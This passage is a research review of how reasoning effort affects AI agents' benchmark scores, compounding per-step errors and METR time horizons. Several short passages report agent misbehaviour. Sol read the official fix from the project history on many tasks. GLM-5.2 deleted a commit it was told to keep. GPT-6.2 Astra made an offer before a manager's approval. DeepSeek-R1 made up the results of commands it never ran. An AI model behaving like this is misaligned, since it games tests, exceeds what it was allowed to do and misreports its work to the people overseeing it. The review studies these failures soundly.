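*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On mathematics, every effort level had the same limit of 128,000 tokens, which avoids one weakness of DeepSeek's comparison. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The SWE-bench Pro scores are for corrected versions of 44 of its tasks.

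| Test and model | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Odds ratio, none → extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AIME 2026* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | over 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 97.0 | about 410 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 | about 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 | about 9 |
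| *Terminal-Bench 2.1* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 1.0 |
| *SWE-bench Pro, corrected* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.3 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 61.4 | 1.5 |
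| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 56.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 1.0 |

On the AIME, all three GPT-5.6 models make most of their gain between no thinking and low effort, and Sol has almost nothing left to gain after that. On Terminal-Bench, Sol and Terra level off at high effort, while Luna is still improving at extra high. On SWE-bench Pro, Sol levels off at low effort. The smaller changes there mean little, since one task is worth 2.3 points and each model tried each task once.

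The objection is therefore partly right. On Terminal-Bench, the GPT-5.6 models gain more from thinking than DeepSeek-V4 did, with odds ratios of 1.9 to 3.7 compared with about 1.4. But their odds ratios on the AIME are still more than 20 times as large as those on Terminal-Bench. Inkling, a new open model from Thinking Machines Lab, scored lower on Terminal-Bench at maximum effort (37.1%) than without thinking (42.7%).

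The limits on each run may have lowered scores at the higher levels, because they count against agents that work for longer. Terminal-Bench stops an agent that runs out of time, and Sun and colleagues counted any SWE-bench Pro run that cost more than $5 as a failure.

Sonnet 5 does as well on Terminal-Bench with thinking off as with thinking on at extra-high effort, and much better than with thinking on at low effort. This is probably because Sun and colleagues turned thinking off without lowering the effort setting, which affects how much a Claude model does as well as how much it thinks. If so, the model did as well by acting thoroughly without thinking as by doing both, and better than by doing little of either.

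Luna also seems to have made up for a lack of thinking by acting more. On tasks it solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort. The runs without thinking cost 4.6 times as much because the model reread a growing record at each step.

### Effort also changes what an agent does

The original SWE-bench Pro gives agents each project's history, which can contain the official fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues made the corrected version by removing the history and blocking most internet access. Among the seven models with a low setting, the average gain from low to the highest effort tested then fell from 29 points to 11, and Sol's fell from 16 to zero. Much of the apparent benefit of effort on the original test came from finding the official fix, which an agent can't do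 for a bug that nobody has fixed.

Agents also check their work more at higher effort. In a sample of runs on the corrected test, all eight models did so, both on tasks they passed at the lowest and highest effort levels and on tasks they failed at both. Extra work can spoil a good result. GLM-5.2 passed a Terminal-Bench task about cleaning up a code repository at a lower effort level, but at maximum effort it also rewrote the repository's history, deleting a commit that the task required it to keep.

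On original SWE-bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every effort level, going from low to extra-high effort raised the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24 and the average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4.

### Where higher effort helps a lot

The gains are largest on longer software tasks. Sun and colleagues analysed published runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long engineering tasks that agents attempted four times at each level. The table shows how often at least one of two attempts succeeded and the average cost per task.

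| Model | Low effort | Extra-high effort | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 70.6% ($0.43) | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 72.0% ($2.38) | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 79.9% ($6.04) | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 64.2% ($17.61) | 2.3 |

Luna's odds ratio is as large as its odds ratio from thinking on the AIME. But at low effort it spent three cents per task, which suggests that it did very little work. Where the records count thinking separately, it made up at most 15% of the cost, and most of the cost was for text that the models read. Higher effort probably helped largely by making the agents keep working. These runs can't show how much of the gain came from thinking, because thinking and acting increased together. Repeating the fixed-budget experiment of Shen and colleagues on a current model would tell us more.

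Thinking more can also save actions. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gave agents five tool-use tasks in a row. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of episodes in which it finished all five from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version. It used about the same number of tokens at each level because the extra reasoning reduced the number of failed searches. Each condition had only 20 episodes, but a change from 10% to 90% is far too large to be luck.

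On other tasks, extra effort soon stops helping. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 carry out a particle-physics analysis and scored it against an expert's. At low effort, none of its three attempts scored above 11% of the expert's result. The averages at medium, high and maximum effort were 36%, 49% and 38%, but three runs per level are too few to rank these three levels, since the attempts at medium effort alone ranged from 8% to 89%. A run at maximum effort cost $69, twice as much as one at medium. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) analysed 140 runs of coding agents and found that effort most clearly affected the resources they used, while its effect on quality depended on the measure.

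A flat curve may also mean that the task is too easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got the same scores at all five effort levels on two programming tasks because it already had full marks at the default level. The researchers had chosen one of the tasks because the model seemed to have missed 2 of 31 points on it, but both deductions came from faults in their checking program.

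The newest models have also gained from higher effort in simulated office work, where they deal with colleagues, customers and managers. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, most at two levels of effort. Higher effort cut failures to take a required action by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. In one task, the agent had to wait for a sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. Even at its highest effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent tested, made the offer too early in two runs out of three.

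## Can a small gain per step produce a large gain on long tasks?

On most agent tests, thinking raises the score by only a few percentage points. It could still make a large difference on long tasks, because a slightly lower error rate at each step compounds over hundreds of steps.

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, an agent gets each one right with probability $p$ whatever happened before, and any mistake ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task it completes half the time:

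$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is close to 1. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can do 69 steps, one at 99.5% can do 138, and one at 99.9% can do 693. On a test of 200 single steps, the first agent would make about two mistakes and the second about one. That difference is too small to tell them apart, even though the second can handle tasks twice as long.

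The agent scores in earlier sections are already scores for whole tasks, so it would be a mistake to apply this multiplication to them. On SWE-bench Verified, thinking raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 73.6% to 80.6%. If all the tasks had the same number of steps and mistakes compounded in this way, thinking would let the model do tasks about 1.4 times as long at the same success rate ($\ln 0.736 / \ln 0.806 \approx 1.4$). On tasks ten times as long, thinking would raise the success rate from 4.7% to 11.6%, an odds ratio of 2.7, compared with 1.5 on the original tasks. A fixed benefit per step should therefore look larger on longer tasks, even though the task length the model can handle at the same success rate still increases only 1.4-fold.

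### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used the compounding argument to question whether AI progress was slowing. To complete tasks of 128 steps instead of 64, a model only has to raise its accuracy per step from 98.9% to 99.5%, and the next doubling takes an even smaller improvement. Short tests can therefore show diminishing returns while the length of task that models can complete grows exponentially.

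They then measured how many steps models could carry out in practice. To test execution separately from planning, they gave the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. A dictionary in the prompt assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

With one word per turn and no thinking, all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. But even the best Qwen3 or Gemma 3 model in this test, which has 32 billion parameters, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Its average accuracy was therefore no more than about 95.5% per step, so it must have become less accurate as the task went on. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, but they had difficulty keeping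 track of the total while doing both.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. They scored each step by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so inheriting a wrong total didn't count as a new mistake. When the history had no mistakes, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models made more new mistakes as the share of mistakes in the history rose, and making the models larger didn't solve this. They call this effect self-conditioning. It may happen because models learn to predict likely text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes.

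Thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Their context also left out their thinking from earlier turns, which may have helped them work through each turn independently. Asking models to check their earlier answers worked less well, partly because thinking models made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing non-thinking models only the most recent turns helped a lot, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on older turns.

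Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words in a single turn and searched for the longest list the models could add up with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| Non-thinking models that answered directly | at most 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps, so the gap between it and R1 is at least 25-fold, much larger than the gain from thinking on most agent tests. But the non-thinking models had to answer immediately and without tools, which makes the task more like a mathematics problem than agent work. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real tasks also require a plan, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which analysed more than 3,100 agent runs, found that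 planning errors and forgetting became the main obstacles as tasks got longer.

An outside record can do some of what thinking did here. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number the entries in a long ledger without thinking, then changed one of its numbers to a value ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When every later message began with the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. However, Serval's program always supplied the correct count, while an agent that keeps its own notes may write down a mistake.

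The newest models still lose accuracy as steps accumulate. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of building working 3D worlds in code, GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of tasks had fallen by 13 steps to roughly a fifth of its score on short tasks. The score fell less when the model ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### The half-life of an agent

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to results from METR, an organisation that measures agents by how long their tasks take skilled people. Ord replaced steps with minutes of human work and assumed that each minute carries the same risk of failure, which is called a constant hazard rate. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

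$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of 19 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of 52 seconds or less. If its horizons became 1.4 times as long, as in the V4-Pro calculation, the 99% horizon would rise from 52 seconds to 74.

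Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, which has an extra parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where the model predicts about 6%.

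### Agents repair some of their mistakes

The derivation assumes that every mistake is fatal. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes in time, only the rest count, and the length becomes

$$n_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{(1-p)(1-r)}$$

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and fixes nine out of ten mistakes completes about as many steps before failing as one that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and fixes none. Thinking could therefore help by preventing mistakes or by fixing them afterwards.

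Results on single questions give some evidence that reasoning training helps models recover from mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small open models with and without this training. When the written reasoning on MATH-500 contained a flaw, the reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the others. If an agent recovered from its mistakes at these rates, reasoning training would cut the share of mistakes that made it fail the task from 82% to 59%, and it could complete tasks about 40% longer. On a logic test, however, the reasoning models recovered less often than the others (11.1% against 24.5%).

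An error message or a failed test can also reveal a mistake, but it may come too late. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In half the runs, the model had made its decisive mistake by step 7. The median run was beyond recovery by about step 12, but outside evidence of the problem didn't appear until about step 16. The annotators knew the runs had failed, which makes a decisive mistake easier to find. Still, most of the failures began with a false belief, so questioning early assumptions before building on them would probably help. A quick check at that point might help as much as thinking.

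How an agent reasons also matters. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents in fully predictable environments. Those that reasoned one step at a time made early mistakes and rarely recovered, while those that explicitly looked ahead and compared whole sequences of actions recovered consistently.

### The risk changes with the length of the task

Self-conditioning breaks the assumption that steps are independent, since one mistake makes the next more likely. A step can also get harder because it belongs to a longer task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of small calculations with thinking on. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the same chain continued to step 48. A second reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96. The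 longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for much of the effect. So thinking doesn't guarantee a constant error rate, and a benefit measured on short tasks may shrink or grow on long ones.

METR's data at first seemed to show the opposite, a risk that falls as the task goes on. Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted them with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter $k$ to the half-life model:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

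Here $\lambda$ sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, rises during the task if $k > 1$ and falls if $k < 1$. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate.

But the curve would look the same if the risk of failure per minute stayed constant within each task and was higher for some tasks than others. Agents would fail nearly all the long, risky tasks, so most of their successes on long tasks would be on the safer ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Ruiqi Zhao proved that success rates at different task lengths can't rule out even a risk per minute that rises within each task.

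The answer affects when deliberation is most useful. If most of the risk comes early, an agent should think hard about its first few decisions and can think less after that. If the risk builds up as the record gets longer, the agent needs to keep checking its work or keep better notes.

### Some tasks fail at one hard step

A long task may also fail because it contains one subtask that the agent can't do. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a response to Ord's model, gives each subtask a random difficulty, so that a longer task is more likely to include a very hard one. The task has $n_T$ random draws and the model has $n_M$, and the model succeeds if the highest draw of all is its own. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is

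$$\frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T} = \frac{1}{1 + t/T_{50}}$$

if the number of subtasks is proportional to the length of the task. The table applies this model and the two survival curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Model of failure | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4% |
| Weibull with $k = 0.6$ | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |
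| Hardest subtask | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 11% |

All three curves are constructed to agree at one hour, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 17. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", because we can't tell from the data which curve is right for very short or very long tasks.

Repeated attempts at the same task give some support to the specific-obstacles explanation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at sets of runs by one agent on one METR task and counted how often the runs all succeeded or all failed. If success depended only on the agent and the length of the task, with independent luck on each run, this should have happened in about 60% of the sets, but it happened in 83%. Agents seem able to do some tasks and not others of the same length, though the result could also mean that some tasks have a higher chance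 of failure at every step.

If one hard step decides the outcome, more care on the easy steps doesn't help, and the value of thinking depends on what makes the hard step hard. Thinking could help a great deal if the agent has to find a clever algorithm, much as in a competition problem, but it can't supply a fact the agent has no way of knowing yet. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on decision points in long tasks, where the right choice depended on how the later work would turn out. Raising reasoning effort from lowest to highest changed GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2. Both models thought longest about the decisions they most often got wrong, probably because the evidence they needed would appear only later.

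## Did time horizons grow faster once reasoning models arrived?

Time horizons did grow faster, according to METR's measurements. From 2019 to early 2025, the length of software tasks that the best agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. Among models released since 2024, it has doubled about every three months. The timing roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models, since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. But some of the early speed-up came from models that did not reason before acting, and the pair of models that comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning shows almost no gain.

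### How METR measures a time horizon

METR described its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with 170 tasks, each scored by a program. Sixty-six of them take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and about 30 hours and cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. For example, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

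METR then paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. METR's researchers estimated the length of tasks for which they had no usable time.

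These people were new to each task. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix some real issues in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" could therefore take someone who knows the code 24 minutes or less.

Next, each agent attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six), and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, it fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

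$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task and $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The slope $\beta$, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, averages roughly 0.6 on these tasks, according to METR's July 2025 follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* With that slope, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

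A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so its chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

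### The record from 2019 to November 2026

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% range of 171 to 249 days. They also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. Using only that year's models, they estimated a doubling time of 104 days, but there were too few models for this estimate to be reliable.

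METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks. The table compares its doubling times with those from the original tasks, after models from later in 2025 had been added.

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row barely reflects the new tasks, because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The other two rows show faster growth on both sets of tasks. Horizons that double every 196 days grow 3.6-fold in a year, while those that double every 89 days grow 17-fold.

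Some of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks. The new task set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new set is better overall but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

The tasks then limited what METR could measure. In May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

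On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon estimates. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays the main results from The Information, a technology news site. The models did worse on METR's new tests of judgment.

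A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the 89 and 131 days that *Time Horizon 1.1* reports. The faster pace has therefore lasted about two years. It hasn't clearly increased again, at least on this measure.

### When did the pace change?

The next table splits the record into shorter spans, because a line fitted to all models "since 2024" includes eight months before o1 and so can't show whether reasoning models started the speed-up. Most of the horizons come from *Time Horizon 1.1*. GPT-2's is a rough range from a January 2026 note by METR, and Claude Opus 4.6's is from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Each doubling time is calculated from the horizons at the two ends of its span, both of which are uncertain estimates.

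| Span | Change in 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.5–3 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 6–8 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to 5–6 minutes | 18–27 months |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 5–6 to 60 minutes | about 2.7 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 1 hour to 5.3 hours | 3.7 months |
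| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5.3 to about 12 hours | 2.1 months |

Estimates of the growth rate in 2024 depend on how much of the slow second span they include. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's figure for 2024 onward is much shorter, probably because a trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the flat stretch between the GPT-4 of November 2023 and GPT-4o, which was hardly better. Measuring from the end of 2023 includes that stretch.

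Greenblatt had also thought developers might reach an eight-hour horizon by then, because they were scaling up reinforcement learning so much. They did not, and he saw no very large jumps. He estimated that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

Among the long spans in the table, time horizons grew fastest from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a period that includes the launch of o1. But METR's early 2025 evaluations show that the rise began before o1. METR found that DeepSeek-V3, with a horizon of about half an hour, was well ahead of GPT-4o and about level with the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, three months before o1-preview. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than o1-preview. Neither version was a reasoning model.

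From 2025 on, the best models were nearly all reasoning models, and the pace stayed high. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more formally on four measures: METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several mathematics tests, a general index that combines many benchmarks, and WeirdML, a machine-learning test. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, used them to predict the results of models released over the following months, then added the next data point and repeated the process.

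On the first three measures taken together, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Time horizons therefore followed the same broad pattern as the mathematics index, a jump followed by faster growth. WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and its record includes only about a year of models released before reasoning models.

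This is good evidence that something changed at about the time reasoning models arrived. It is weaker evidence that reasoning itself caused the change, because the reasoning models are nearly all newer than the others. Epoch AI notes that developers also increased reinforcement learning and the computation used for each answer within the same few months. Several curves that accelerate without a break also predicted individual measures well.

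Progress may also have sped up later. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That was a year after o1, so the arrival of reasoning models can't by itself explain the speed-up.

### DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3

The timing of the trend says little about any single cause, so a matched pair of models is more useful. METR tested both DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share a base network. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives R1 a horizon of slightly over 35 minutes and V3 slightly under 33. With the average slope of 0.6, that difference would multiply the odds of success on any given task by

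$$e^{0.6 \times \log_2(35/33)} \approx 1.05$$

R1's odds of success were about six times V3's on the AIME and 1.3 times V3's on SWE-bench Verified. METR found no significant improvement from V3 to R1 on its own tasks and called this "striking", especially because the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview was much larger.

The match was close but imperfect. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), published three weeks earlier, reported a horizon of slightly over 30 minutes for V3 on 83 tasks, with a limit of 2 million tokens per run. R1 was tested on 76 tasks with a limit of 8 million. Using 30 minutes for V3 would raise the odds ratio to about 1.14, which is still small.

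A bigger complication is that METR's scaffold also made V3 plan and compare options in writing, though without a reasoning model's long thinking. At every step, V3 wrote a plan and proposed three commands that followed it and three that ignored it. It then scored all six twice, and the scaffold ran the command with the best average. V3 had done worse with a simpler scaffold, so this one may have narrowed R1's lead over V3.

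R1 also had trouble acting as an agent. In its thinking, it sometimes made up the result of a command it had not run. Sometimes it issued no command, or several when METR had asked for one. It was bad at recovering from mistakes and repeatedly tried to debug code that it should have rewritten. METR's scaffold removed R1's earlier thinking from the record, which METR found helped on its practice tasks when combined with other changes. METR speculated that basic training for agent work could improve R1 a good deal.

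RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, gave similar results. R1 matched a person at the 28th percentile when both had 16 hours per task, and V3 matched a person at the 24th percentile when both had eight. METR judged R1 to be about as good as V3 on these problems and far worse than o1 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The pair shows that a model could learn to reason very well about mathematics and contest programming while barely increasing the length of the tasks it could complete as an agent. But R1 was an early model with little training in tool use, so the result can't be generalized to reasoning models that developers later trained as agents.

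### Did reliable performance speed up as well?

A 50% success rate is too low for much practical use, so METR also reports 80% horizons. In the original data, the two grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 213 days at 80% and every 212 days at 50%. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, whereas the half-life model predicts a third.

The 80% horizon seems to have grown more slowly than the 50% horizon in the first half of 2025. A post by tdo in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5, released that August, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures were 59 and 15 minutes, so the 50% horizon grew 2.3-fold between the two models and the 80% horizon grew 1.7-fold. o3 and Claude Opus 4 had both reached 20 minutes at 80%.

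The two figures were much further apart by Claude Opus 4.6, but this may come from the shape of the curve. A March 2026 note by METR explains that the logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very easy task. When the model does fail a few, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter, so it crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one.

A few failures on easy tasks can make a model's reliability appear to lag. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell from roughly ten to about four, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

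The 80% figure also comes from the fitted curve, not a separate measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so a model that improves on tasks it rarely solves can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need roughly 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none faulty. It's unclear from the record whether reasoning models increased agents' reliability at the same rate as the length of tasks agents can complete.

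### How much of the speed-up could be measurement error?

The horizons of the newest models are very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's March note lists several reasonable changes to the analysis that would lower its estimate:

- Other curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public takes Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because it did very well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.
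- Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to 60%.

The last of these matters most for the speed-up, because errors in human times tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Four out of five of METR's estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so large errors are possible, and more of the tasks recorded as longest will have been overestimated than underestimated. Only recent models solve enough of these tasks for the errors to affect their horizons much, so growth would look faster than it was. In its January note, METR also warns that most of the longest tasks have estimated times, so a consistent error in the estimates could lead it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

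Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, just over 11 months apart, the time horizon rose from one hour to 12, doubling every 3.2 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 30% lower and the older one is right, the doubling time becomes roughly 3.7 months. With the full 60% reduction, it becomes roughly 5 months. That is still faster than the long-run trend of doubling every seven months, but most of the speed-up would be gone.

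ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3 without changing the growth rate. Whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and growth has been faster than it appears.

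METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In an October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

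This affects the timing because much of the rise from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls in the flat range. On METR's figures, more than two-thirds of the doublings in time horizon between the two models lie below 30 minutes. The jump in late 2024 might look large only because the tasks in that range are about equally hard.

But another of Nguyen and Fithian's results makes this less likely. They estimated each model's general ability from its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's method seems to have been tracking ability, because it forces a straight line through the flat range. The minutes on the chart are unreliable in that range, but the models' abilities did rise quickly at that point. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

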